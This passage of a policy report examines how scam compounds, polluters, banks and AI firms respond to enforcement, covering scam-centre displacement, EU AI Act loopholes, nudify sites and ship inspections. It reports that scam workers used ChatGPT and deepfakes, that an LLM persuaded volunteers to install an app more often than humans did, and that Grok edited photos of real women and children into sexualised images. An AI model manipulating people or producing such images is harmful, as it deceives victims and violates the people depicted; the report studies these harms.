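The gangs also need to launder what they steal. In 2025 the largest market for this was Huione Guarantee, a platform based in Phnom Penh whose vendors sold laundering services, stolen data and AI tools. The platform and its vendors received at least $24 billion in cryptocurrency over four years, according to the UNODC study as quoted in FullyCrypto's *Crypto Crime Rings Have Globalized, UN Warns*. This figure is turnover, so it may count the same money more than once as it passes between vendors, and it doesn't measure victims' losses.

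### What the totals count

Published totals for the industry differ mainly because they count different things. UNODC (2024) estimated what victims in one region lost, while its 2025 study estimated what the centres earned. The UN human rights office estimated revenue, according to *Crime Justice Trends Quarterly* (2026), published by UNICRI, the UN's crime research institute. UNODC's July 2026 assessment covers more countries than its 2024 estimate (Koroleva, 2026, *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*). The figure for American victims comes from *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

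| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $18–37 billion | Losses in 2023 to scams on people in East and Southeast Asia | UNODC |
| Just under $40 billion | Yearly profits of Southeast Asia's large scam centres | UNODC |
| $43.8 billion | Yearly revenue of scam operations in the Mekong region, out of $64 billion worldwide | UNICRI |
| $88.3–114.1 billion | Losses in 2025 to scams in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand | Koroleva |
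| At least $10 billion | Americans' losses in 2024 to scams based in Southeast Asia | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |

Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that losses at least tripled from 2023. The top of the range rose about threefold, from $37 billion to $114.1 billion, but part of the increase comes from adding Australia and New Zealand to the count.

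The $43.8 billion revenue estimate may be too high. The human rights office estimates that at least 300,000 people work in the Mekong operations, which implies revenue of about $146,000 per worker a year. But victims usually sent a few thousand dollars, according to The Jakarta Post's *Inside the economics of Southeast Asia’s scam centers* (2026). At $3,000 a victim, each worker would need about 49 paying victims a year. Gressel and colleagues report that losses frequently reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, which would make the total more plausible.

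Victims and offenders are often on different continents. Much of the misuse is in Cambodia and Myanmar if we count it by where the scammer sits, but a large share is in rich countries with capable police if we count it by who loses money. People are also harmed inside the scam compounds, where UNODC has identified workers from at least 80 countries and territories.

### What the raids did

From October 2023 a rebel alliance fought its way into Kokang, a scam hub on Myanmar's border with China. In 2024 the Philippines banned offshore gambling companies, some of which had become fronts for fraud. Authorities in Laos arrested 771 suspects in the Golden Triangle, where Laos, Myanmar and Thailand meet, according to NYSEAN's *Transnational Crime Steals Billions in Southeast Asia*.

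In September 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned people and companies behind major online fraud hubs in Myanmar and Cambodia. A month later the United States and Britain sanctioned the Prince Group, which they accuse of running compounds across Cambodia. US prosecutors indicted its chairman, Chen Zhi, and seized about $15 billion in Bitcoin. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and extradited him to China.

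By June 2026 demolition crews had torn down buildings at KK Park and Shwe Kokko, two of Myanmar's best-known scam compounds, but according to the Thai news site Prachatai's *ทุบตึกเคเคปาร์ค-ชเวก๊กโก่ แต่สแกมเมอร์ไม่ได้หายไปไหน!* (2026), the scammers had not gone away.

Cambodia's crackdown began in July 2025 and grew more aggressive in early 2026, according to Humanity Research Consultancy's *The Scam Compounds Brief* (2026). By March, the government had reported that more than 210,000 foreigners linked to scams had left since mid-2025, according to the consultancy. The government also reported closing 200 locations and bringing 79 cases against nearly 700 alleged ringleaders and associates, according to Nation Thailand's *Cambodia scam centres grow despite crackdown, Amnesty says*.

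Amnesty International, however, identified 86 scam compounds in Cambodia in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier, according to *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (The Straits Times, 2026). The government had intervened at only 24 of them, according to *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (AsiaOne, 2026).

The rise from 53 to 86 doesn't prove that the industry grew. Amnesty found signs that compounds were splitting into smaller sites, and a compound that splits into three adds two to the count even if it hires no one. Researchers may also have become better at finding sites. The government's count of closures can overstate the damage to the industry, because a gang that moves to a villa across town adds to the count but loses little. Associated Press' *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026) quotes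 Seong Jae Shin of UNODC as saying of the raided centres that "none of the operations stopped".

### The same gangs or new ones?

Reports that scams have "spread" to a country can mean a gang moved there, a gang opened a branch there, or local criminals copied the idea, but only a move counts as displacement.

| Place | What investigators found | Link to an earlier site |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Police charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese in October 2026 | Police traced equipment and data to Cambodia |
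| Madagascar | Authorities dismantled 13 compounds in August and September 2026 | News agencies report a move from Cambodia |
| Sri Lanka | Police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners between January and May 2026 | Authorities and researchers infer a move from Cambodia and Myanmar |
| China | Former compound workers run small scams from flats and offices | The same people, often in new operations |
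| Nigeria | A raid in December 2024 caught 148 Chinese nationals | Chinese networks, with no earlier site identified |
| Ghana | Over a dozen Nigerians left a centre after a rescue in 2023 | None known |

The Vietnamese case is the best documented. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) reports that the group rented a hotel in Thanh Hoa province from June 2026, during Cambodia's crackdown. Police traced the group's equipment and data, so their evidence went beyond a similar method. But Vietnam is not an obvious choice for a gang that wants little policing, and police had charged the group within about four months. The gang did not hire Vietnamese staff or target Vietnamese victims, apparently to avoid attention.

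Sri Lanka fits the hypothesis better. Authorities and researchers think gangs moved there for its relaxed visa rules, good telecoms and relatively weak enforcement against cybercrime. But the first two would attract gangs even if enforcement were strong, and the arrest totals can't show which of the three mattered most.

IANS's *Chinese scam networks shift operations from Cambodia to Madagascar amid crackdown* (2026), which summarises a report by the news agency AFP, states that authorities in Madagascar extradited 148 Chinese nationals to China. According to Le, Ugandan survivors told Humanity Research Consultancy that Chinese bosses had recruited people for Madagascar after they returned from Southeast Asian compounds. Their account is evidence that experienced workers moved, though not necessarily a whole gang.

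Cambodia's crackdown can't explain the scam operations raided in Africa in 2024 and early 2025, because the raids came first. The gangs may have moved there after earlier pressure in Myanmar, or they may have been growing. *The Scam Compounds Brief Special Issue* (Humanity Research Consultancy, 2026) notes that by 2017 the Chinese government was claiming that Chinese and Taiwanese scam groups had operated in at least 40 countries. Most documented sites outside Southeast Asia are outposts under one leadership team, not compounds with a landlord and many tenants, and a gang can open an outpost without closing its existing sites.

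Some countries that hosted these groups before the pandemic have had no public reports of them since 2020. The groups may have left because enforcement was strong, or they may still be there without anyone investigating. Detection bias makes these explanations hard to tell apart.

Benedikt Hofmann, UNODC's regional representative, described the spread of online fraud operations as natural expansion and a hedge against future disruption. But he also said that when authorities act against the operations in one area, they "simply migrate".

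Raids can also produce new gangs. Vietnamese investigator Ngo Minh Hieu told Le that most scammers who moved to Vietnam have started their own small operations, using what they learned in Cambodia. Telegram vendors sell them money-laundering services, stolen data and scripts, and Hieu estimates that a 15-person operation costs less than $4,000 to start. Chiang's team has seen experienced managers post CVs that list the markets they have targeted and the size of their teams.

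No one has shown how much of the industry moved. The arrests and extraditions in Vietnam, Madagascar and Sri Lanka involved roughly 1,200 people, 0.6% of the 210,000 who Cambodia says left. Police catch only some offenders, so the number who restarted abroad could be many times higher. But some of the 210,000 will have gone home for good, and others remain stranded. The crackdown left tens of thousands of migrants at risk of being trafficked again, according to OPB's *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions* (2026).

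### Unable or unwilling

Gangs that settle where police leave them alone may be looking for a state that is unable to stop them or one that is unwilling to. An unable state lacks the investigators, money or control of territory to stop them, while an unwilling state could act but chooses not to, sometimes because officials share the profits.

Much of the Southeast Asian evidence suggests that authorities are unwilling to police scam operations. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that compound managers secured protection from local authorities. The Jakarta Post's *Crackdown in Cambodia but scams live on* (2025) reports that scams restart when the pressure subsides because the elites who cover for the operators remain untouched. Mark Taylor, who used to work for the US aid agency in Cambodia, told Le that the authorities arrested forced labourers but avoided most of the bosses.

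The crackdowns were fast and did not require years of police training first, which also suggests that the authorities could have acted earlier. If Cambodia's figures are even roughly right, its campaign drove out more than 200,000 people in less than a year. In Myanmar, militias released thousands of workers within weeks of pressure from China and Thailand.

Corruption can also occur in capable states. In their case against Chen Zhi, US prosecutors allege that the Prince Group bribed officials in China's police and state security ministries for protection and advance notice of raids.

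China is the clearest example of a capable state that enforces selectively. Its prosecutors charged about 78,000 people with online fraud in 2024, 54% more than the year before. But a 2021 opinion from its highest court on scams run from abroad mentioned only victims inside China. According to the US commission, gangs in Southeast Asia began switching to foreign victims almost immediately. Another opinion in July 2024 made clear that defrauding foreigners is also a crime, yet the commission knows of only about 40 Chinese cases against operations inside China that target foreigners.

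Some of this is inability, because foreign victims almost never complain to Chinese police, which leaves prosecutors without evidence. The commission also studies China as a security rival, so its view of Beijing's motives deserves some caution. Still, the change in victims is a kind of displacement that a map of scam compounds would not show. The gangs could stay where they were and target people whose complaints would not reach anyone able to arrest the gang members. The group in Vietnam did the same by avoiding Vietnamese victims.

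The commission reports that gangs expanding abroad target countries with high corruption and limited government capacity. Those conditions often occur together, so it is hard to tell which one attracts the gangs. Comparing countries with similar police budgets but different levels of corruption would help. The answer affects policy, because extra training and equipment can help a police force that lacks resources but will do little where commanders are protecting a gang's compound, and sanctions on the protectors make more sense there.

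### Does AI make the compound unnecessary?

AI was routine in the compounds by 2024. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late that year reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish their English, translate, and draft replies based on a victim's chat history. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. The teams also used face-swapping software on short video calls to convince victims that the person in the profile photos was real.

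Translation makes it easier for gangs to switch to victims in another country when one country's police become a threat. The US commission describes a Kenyan man, trafficked to KK Park, who used ChatGPT to pass as a Texas cattle rancher. UNODC's July 2026 assessment describes live deepfake video and voice calls, and translation that lets gangs work in many languages at once.

How much AI increases fraudsters' income is uncertain. INTERPOL (2026) says AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis found the same ratio in revenue rather than profit. Scams with payment links to AI vendors took $3.2 million per operation, against $719,000 for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. Large gangs probably buy more AI tools and would have earned more than small ones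 even without them, so the ratio doesn't show how much AI adds.

Gressel and colleagues ran a small experiment to test whether an AI could do the workers' job. For a week, 22 volunteers messaged two partners, believing that both were human, though one was an LLM. Each partner then asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) agreed when the LLM asked, and about four (18%) when the human did. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, and a practised scammer might have done better. Nobody asked the volunteers for money. But the experiment suggests that an LLM can build the trust that the rest of the scam depends on.

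If an LLM could do all the messaging, the 300-person operation in Myanmar would need only the 13% who do other work, or about 39 people. They could work from a few flats, with no dormitories to guard and no captives who might escape and alert an embassy. The gang would need a protected zone less, and raids on buildings would achieve less. The gang would still need money launderers, and the insiders said gangs trust only senior staff with the final stage, when the victim hands over the money.

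Insiders said AI had not replaced trafficked workers by 2025 because trafficked labour was still cheaper. Models have since become much more capable, and INTERPOL reports that AI agents can plan and carry out whole fraud campaigns. Yet in March 2026 the US commission found that compounds were still using AI mainly to make workers more effective, and that it had not reduced the scale of trafficking. Gangs were also using AI to write more convincing fake job advertisements.

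The raids explain the move from compounds to villas and hotels without AI, although automation would bring a similar change. If gangs do replace their workers with AI, enforcement could weaken. Ang (2025), in *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia's scam complexes*, reports experts' fear that foreign governments will lose interest once fewer of their citizens are at risk of trafficking.

Recruitment advertisements would probably show such a change early, since a gang that has automated its messaging has no reason to advertise for people to do it. Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian security analyst, has collected 4,991 scam job advertisements posted on Telegram between 2023 and 2026. The gangs are still hiring. In late October 2026, a recruiter in a channel for jobs in Cambodia offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a model to work night shifts in Pakistan. Ngeth says such advertisements are usually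 for women to appear on video calls in romance scams, a job that face-swapping software was expected to make unnecessary.

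## Do AI companies and their users seek out the lightest rules?

A company that puts its next data centre in a country with lighter rules may break no law and can announce the move publicly, whereas a gang that moves its scam compound from Cambodia to Sri Lanka breaks the law in both countries. Economists have studied lawful moves of this kind for decades, with much better data than anyone has on criminals.

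Regulatory arbitrage becomes unlawful when a company lies about what it does or where it does it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the legal term "avoision" for a grey area, in which conduct obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for example, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants that had similar qualities but fell outside the legal definition, so they didn't have to move or lie.

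### Do factories leave when pollution rules tighten?

The pollution haven hypothesis predicts that when one country tightens its environmental rules, polluting industry moves to countries that haven't. Battery recycling is one of the clearest cases. In 2009 the United States cut its limit on lead in the air by 90%, while Mexico left its limit unchanged. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) traced what happened to the plants that recover lead from old batteries.

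Lead in the air fell sharply around the American plants that had to meet tighter US lead standards. US exports of used batteries to Mexico were flat from 2005 to 2008, then rose fourfold between January 2009 and December 2014, according to NBER's summary *Tighter US Lead Pollution Standards Shifted Industry to Mexico* (2021). The value added by Mexican recyclers grew 62% from 2003 to 2008 and 243% from 2008 to 2013. Low birthweight also became more common within two miles of the Mexican plants than two to four miles away.

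This is displacement in the full sense, but batteries are easy to truck across a border, and the recovered lead sells anywhere.

Across whole economies the effect is much harder to find. Carril-Caccia, Cuadros and Milgram Baleix (2026), in *Environmental regulation and FDI*, examined 79,696 foreign investment projects in manufacturing between 2003 and 2018. They used a gravity model, which predicts investment between two countries from features such as their size and the distance between them, and found that environmental rules had no significant effect overall. In polluting industries, though, investment shifted from rich countries that tightened their rules to low- and middle-income ones. In clean industries, new plants tended to stay in or move to countries with fairly strict rules, perhaps because companies value a green reputation.

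Chiappini and Gerard (2025), in *Environmental regulation and foreign direct investments*, did find a general effect across 111 countries from 2001 to 2018. Weaker rules went with more foreign investment, especially in emerging markets and where corruption was higher. The disagreement may come partly from how strictness was measured. Carril-Caccia and colleagues relied on executives' opinions of how strict each country was, while Chiappini and Gerard built an index that separates formal policy from enforcement.

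Using their index, Chiappini and Gerard found that investment responded more to formal policy than to enforcement. An investor can read a law before building a factory but may have trouble finding out how often inspectors visit. Enforcement is also harder to measure. They inferred it from the gap between a country's predicted and actual emissions, and a noisy measure like that tends to make an effect look smaller than it is.

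The cost of moving explains much of the mixed evidence. ProMarket's *Concerns about green regulation pushing industry to pollution havens may be overstated* (2026) explains that cement and steel plants depend on local customers and infrastructure, so a stricter rule may lead a company to cut output or delay investment without moving abroad. Market size, suppliers and skilled workers usually matter more to a company than compliance costs. Dechezlepretre and Sato's review of the earlier literature, *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (2017), similarly found that environmental rules can affect where plants locate in the short run, mostly in pollution- and energy-intensive sectors, but that the effect is small compared with general trends in production.

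### Where banks sent their money

Money is easier to move than a steel plant, so banks should be better candidates for regulatory arbitrage. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, studied lending and investment by banks from 26 mostly rich countries in 120 recipient countries between 1996 and 2007. Their main outcome was the yearly growth in these foreign claims:

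bank flow = 100 × (ln FC this year − ln FC last year)

Researchers compared surveys of each country's banking rules with the total that banks from one country hold in another. That total grew by an average of about 2.9% a year.

Banks moved money towards countries with lighter rules. Other things equal, inflows to the recipient with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities could be expected to grow 2.25 percentage points a year faster than inflows to the one with the most. If that difference lasted ten years, foreign banks' claims in the less restrictive country would be about 25% larger. Stricter capital rules, which limit how much a bank can lend relative to its owners' stake, also pushed money out. When these rules were stricter by one standard deviation, a typical difference between countries, outflows from a source country grew 1.05 points faster and inflows to a recipient grew 0.77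 points slower.

But lax rules attracted far more money to advanced economies with strong property and creditor rights. In the model of inflows, a one-standard-deviation improvement in creditor rights went with about 6 points of extra growth, compared with 1.23 points for an equally large weakening of disclosure standards. Banks wanted light rules in places where courts would make borrowers repay, rather than in states too weak to enforce anything.

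Houston and colleagues acknowledge that causation could run the other way, with governments changing their rules in response to the money. Their results held when they tested for this in several ways, but such tests can't completely rule out reverse causation.

Later studies have supported the basic finding but changed its interpretation. Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, describes research with Andrew Karolyi on 916 cross-border bank takeovers from 1995 to 2012. Buyers tended to come from strictly regulated countries, but they did not necessarily choose targets in the weakest ones. Target banks' share prices rose more when the buyer came from a stricter country, which Taboada takes as a sign that buyers bring better supervision with them. But share prices reflect gains to owners, and taxpayers may bear part of the risk.

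Arbitrage also varies over time. The Center for Global Development's *Do Multinational Banks Engage in Regulatory Arbitrage through Their Loan Location Decisions?* describes a study of 214,000 contributions to cross-border syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly, between 1999 and 2014. The share routed through subsidiaries in countries with laxer capital rules than the bank's home country peaked in 2008 and then fell, possibly because supervisors became stricter after the financial crisis. Weaker banks were more likely to use such subsidiaries. Banks also preferred to lend from the borrower's own country, where they could learn more about the borrower, and this sometimes outweighed the appeal of lighter rules.

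*Supervisory arbitrage and real effects* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2025) comes closest to testing displacement. When a bank's home supervisor agreed to cooperate with supervisors in some countries, the bank's subsidiaries in other countries lent more and charged less. A one-standard-deviation rise in cooperation increased lending by an estimated two standard deviations, or nearly so, which is suspiciously large, and the final sample had only 1,617 loans. But the direction fits the theory. The extra loans went mostly to safer companies that the bank already knew, and those companies invested more and earned higher profits. A country that gains in this way has a reason to keep its supervision loose.

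### Would AI developers leave?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. A month later, in a British consultation on copyright, OpenAI argued that talent and investment in AI infrastructure would go where the rules encouraged development. Google has also warned that misguided regulation could damage innovation and national competitiveness.

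The warning is plausible in some respects. A developer can train a model in one country and sell it over the internet in many others, so it doesn't need customers where it trains. Companies also choose a location each time they build a data centre. Research on German companies, which Carril-Caccia and colleagues cite, found that strict environmental rules discouraged new plants in polluting industries much more than takeovers of existing ones.

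A country with almost no oversight and weak institutions, however, would be an odd place to train a leading model. A developer needs electricity, capital, advanced chips and researchers from a small pool who may not want to move. The bank evidence also suggests that investors want reliable courts, and a company with billions of dollars in equipment and trade secrets has good reason to want them too.

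Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that governments that sacrifice regulation to win an AI race assume that a burst of speed will create a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers substantially, and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than the lack of safeguards takes away. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, and against the first cites one public ranking in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

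The evidence on the second assumption is more mixed than Abiri allows. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, so it isn't the lawless rival some lobbyists describe. But those rules delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by about six months, a long time if leads last only months. Abiri would answer that such a short lead isn't worth a permanent risk, and that later Chinese models were approved within weeks. That answer works better for a country than for a company, which could lose its customers in six months.

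Abiri also cites companies that tested products under a British financial regulator's supervision and then attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Since the regulator chose which companies to admit, those companies may have been stronger from the start. A survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth was about digital assets, not AI.

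Few relocations are documented, and most of the evidence consists of threats and surveys. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. In a survey by the British network Tech Nation, 43% of founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. But considering a move takes little commitment, and Tech Nation's evidence also pointed to shortages of capital and talent. The legal scholar Anu Bradford likewise attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

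Companies can withhold a product from a market, which is cheaper than moving. In 2024, Meta kept its multimodal Llama models (those that handle images as well as text) out of the EU, citing uncertainty about European rules, but did not move its researchers or data centres.

### Sidestepping the EU AI Act without moving

The EU AI Act covers companies based anywhere if they sell an AI system in the EU, put it into service there or produce output that people use there. A developer that moves from Paris to Dubai and keeps its European customers is therefore still subject to it. The American lead standard, by contrast, applied to the air near a plant, so a company could escape it by moving the plant.

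The size of the EU market gives foreign developers a reason to follow EU rules, but they don't have to follow those rules everywhere they sell. A developer can sell the same model worldwide and give fuller documentation only to European customers, at little extra cost. Safety measures built into the model are harder to vary by country, so European requirements for them could also affect users elsewhere.

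Yew and colleagues list ways a company might reduce its obligations and still sell in Europe. They cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for one system, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. Both expenses give companies a reason to look for loopholes.

| What the company targets | A possible manoeuvre | An older precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The Act's scope | Have a person outside the EU read the AI's output and make the decision that affects EU users | Seed producers who used radiation to avoid rules on modified crops |
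| Its exemptions | Present commercial work as research, or publish a model as open source while withholding key parts | Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for science |
| Its categories | Market a system for schools as a general-purpose model, which carries lighter duties | Chrysler, which designed a car to count as a light truck under US environmental rules |

These are predictions, as the law was new when Yew and colleagues wrote and they found little documentation of companies using these manoeuvres. Some may also fail in court. In a case under Illinois's privacy law, Google argued that the law did not apply because it processed the photographs on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, since Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois. The drafters of the AI Act also anticipated that providers might keep a system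 abroad to avoid the law, and extended it to output that a provider intends for use in the EU.

Whether the loopholes matter will depend on who enforces the Act. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities handle most of the rest. Inspectors have to tell whether a person made a decision or just approved whatever the AI suggested, which takes technical staff and access to the company's records. Member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. The Act requires governments to give these authorities enough money and staff, but a country can name an existing agency and give it no extra inspectors.

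If enforcement is uneven within the EU, AI companies could seek out countries with weaker regulators. A provider of a high-risk system from outside the EU has to appoint a representative in the EU and can choose the country. Authorities elsewhere should still be able to act against a system sold on their own territory, but a company might reasonably prefer to deal mainly with an overworked regulator. The bank studies make this a serious possibility. The number of technical staff and investigations in each country might reveal it, but a list of appointed authorities wouldn't.

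### Demanding laws in countries with little leverage

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) examines AI rules in countries without a leading AI developer. It covers 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, and four areas: assessing severe risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 have provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of all provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

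Wealth doesn't predict which countries want strict rules. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations for AI providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several rich G7 countries. Several richer countries rely mostly on guidance and voluntary tools. So a company looking for the lightest law would not necessarily find it in the country with the fewest inspectors.

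This is consistent with the earlier finding by Adams and colleagues that binding rules are rarer in the Global South, because an average across many countries can hide a few ambitious ones. Drafts can also change or fail, and a law that passes still needs an enforcer. Almost every body that evaluates AI in the sample lacks the power to act on what it finds, and about four in five of the institutions involved received their mandates before general-purpose AI became an issue.

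Countries like Kenya also lack leverage over foreign companies, as Vilas Dhar argued. The EU can threaten to close a market that few developers would give up, but a developer could ignore the same threat from Kenya or withdraw its product. The developer wouldn't have to relocate to do either, so a study that counted relocations would miss the problem.

### Users who choose a service

Users can switch between AI services much more easily than developers can move between countries. For example, someone who wants to make a sexualised deepfake, a fake image that places a real person's likeness in a sexual scene, usually needs only a web search to find a service that allows it.

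The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, had no specific ban on making intimate images of people without their consent or on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to *Risk without borders*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank. Its labelling requirement gives victims weak protection, since people can get around the requirement and a label doesn't undo the harm. The Act also exempts personal, non-professional use. EU lawmakers left such offences to criminal law and other legislation, which makes sense inside the EU but leaves a gap in any country that copies the Act without those other laws.

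"Nudify" sites specialise in turning ordinary photographs into fake nudes. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 of them in August 2024, after finding that the sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. Like predatory journals, they attract customers by leaving out the checks that others in their field apply.

In early 2026 a similar scandal occurred on a much larger service, the social network X. Users found that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images and post them publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened investigations. X first limited image generation in public replies to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing real people into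 revealing clothing and would block some image requests in countries where they were illegal.

The company behind Grok had plenty of money and expertise, so the distinction between unable and unwilling institutions explains the case better than any ranking by wealth. Two middle-income countries were also among the first to act. Blocking a website takes far fewer investigators than building a case against its owner. However, it also cuts off lawful users, and people can get around it with software that hides their location.

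Blocking requests by country is also a weak remedy because it depends on where the user is, while the harm falls on the person in the picture. A user in a country without a ban could still make an image of a woman who lives in a country that has one.

When Grok tightened its rules, casual users who had made images because the tool was already open had little reason to look for another, but someone determined to humiliate a particular person could easily have switched to a nudify site. Researchers could test whether users switched by comparing visits to nudify sites from Indonesia and Malaysia, which blocked Grok, with visits from similar countries that didn't, before and after January 2026. A larger rise where Grok was blocked would suggest that users had moved, provided that the count allowed for people who hid their location.

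### When the model is on the user's own computer

Developers can also publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that the model needs to run. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download a copy and use it without an account. According to Stanford figures cited by Abiri, developers released 65.7% of new foundation models (large models that other products build on) as open source in 2023, up from 44.4% in 2022.

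A user who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't need to find a lenient company or country. The developer can't see the requests or ban the user, and releasing a safer version doesn't change the copies already in circulation. Copies of the hacking tool ARTEX also survived after its developer took the code down.

Most people won't install a model themselves, so many depend on a website or app that runs one for them. A site operator who builds on an open model doesn't need permission from an AI developer and can reopen under a new name fairly cheaply. But the operator still needs web hosting, a way to collect payments and a way for customers to find the site, and authorities can pressure the companies that provide these services.

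Open models also have large benefits. A university or small company can study one, adapt it to a local language and keep sensitive data on its own machines. Countries that depend on foreign developers can keep using a model they have downloaded, because nobody can withdraw it. The Act reflects some of these benefits by exempting open models from part of its requirements, unless it classes them as posing systemic risk.

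A government can order a company to change an online service after people start misusing it, but such an order cannot change copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Any check on the model itself has to come before release, and most governments have no leading developer within their borders on which they could impose one.

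## What happened when other fields pressed or supported their weakest members?

Coastal countries once had as little say over foreign ships as most governments now have over AI models. The country that registered a ship was mainly responsible for checking it, and some countries barely tried. Coastal countries solved part of the problem by inspecting foreign ships in port. Airline regulators and governments fighting money laundering have also spent years dealing with states that can't or won't police their own companies, so there is a record of what pressure and help achieved.

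### Inspecting the ship instead of trusting the flag

A shipowner can register a ship in almost any country that will take it. *Flags of Convenience*, by the campaign group NGO Shipbreaking Platform, describes registries that compete for owners by keeping taxes, fees and regulation light. Many of these countries have ratified the safety treaties but lack the resources or the will to enforce them. Owners can also change flag quickly, a form of regulatory arbitrage known as flag hopping that requires only new paperwork.

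According to Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (2010), in *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*, eight North Sea states responded in 1978 by agreeing to coordinate inspections of foreign ships. These inspections are called port state control, and nine regional agreements on them later covered almost all maritime countries. The best known, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), includes Canada and most of coastal Europe.

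Its members don't have enough inspectors to examine every ship that calls. According to *Review of Ship Risk Analyses Through Deficiencies Found in Port State Inspections* (2025), they first rate each ship as low, standard or high risk. The rating depends on several factors, including the ship's age, flag, management company, record over the past 36 months and classification society, the organisation that certifies its condition. An inspector then goes aboard, checks the certificates, and looks more closely if something seems wrong. A ship with serious defects can't leave until the owner fixes them.

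Ships that keep failing inspections can lose access to every port in the Paris MoU, a regional agreement on ship inspections. Dutch inspectors detained the *Ceyo*, a Tanzanian-flagged ship, in Amsterdam in November 2025. It was the ship's third detention in the region in 24 months, and Tanzania is on the Paris MoU's black list, so every member port must now refuse the ship, according to the Paris MoU's *M/V "CEYO"* (2026).

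Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections, 688 detentions and 19 banned ships across the region in 2025. Flags go on a white, grey or black list based on three years of results. The benchmark is a detention rate of 7%, with a margin for chance. Cameroon had 44 detentions in 138 inspections. The benchmark rate would have produced about 10, and the margin raises the limit to 15.

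| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The Marshall Islands, Liberia and Panama run large registries open to foreign owners, and their ships account for about a third of all inspections in the region. All three are on the white list, so a flag that competes on low taxes can still keep unsafe ships out. It has a commercial reason to do so, because only ships with white-listed flags can count as low risk, and low-risk ships face fewer inspections.

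These figures come from foreign inspectors, so they don't depend on how thoroughly a flag state inspects its own ships. But inspectors target ships that already look risky, which probably exaggerates the difference between the best and worst flags.

### Did the ships get safer?

Ships tend to have fewer defects after an inspection. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, followed ships through 874 repeat inspections in Swedish data from 1996 to 2001 and found 63% fewer defects at the next inspection. Part of that drop may be chance, since a ship inspected in an unusually bad state would probably look better on its next visit anyway. The data also omit ships whose owners responded by never sending them back to Sweden.

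The Paris region's own totals suggest a real improvement that didn't last. The region replaced routine inspections with the risk-based system in 2011. Between 2008 and 2017, inspections fell from roughly 24,000 a year to 18,000 and recorded defects from 80,000 to 41,000, according to SWZ Maritime, a Dutch trade magazine. Defects per inspection therefore fell from 3.3 to 2.3. Inspectors who concentrate on riskier ships should find more defects per inspection if the ships haven't changed, so the fall is encouraging, although owners may simply have scrapped old ships during the trade slump after 2008. In 2025, however, inspectors recorded 51,797 defects, or 3.1 per inspection. The Paris MoU can't attribute the rising detention rate to any one kind of defect.

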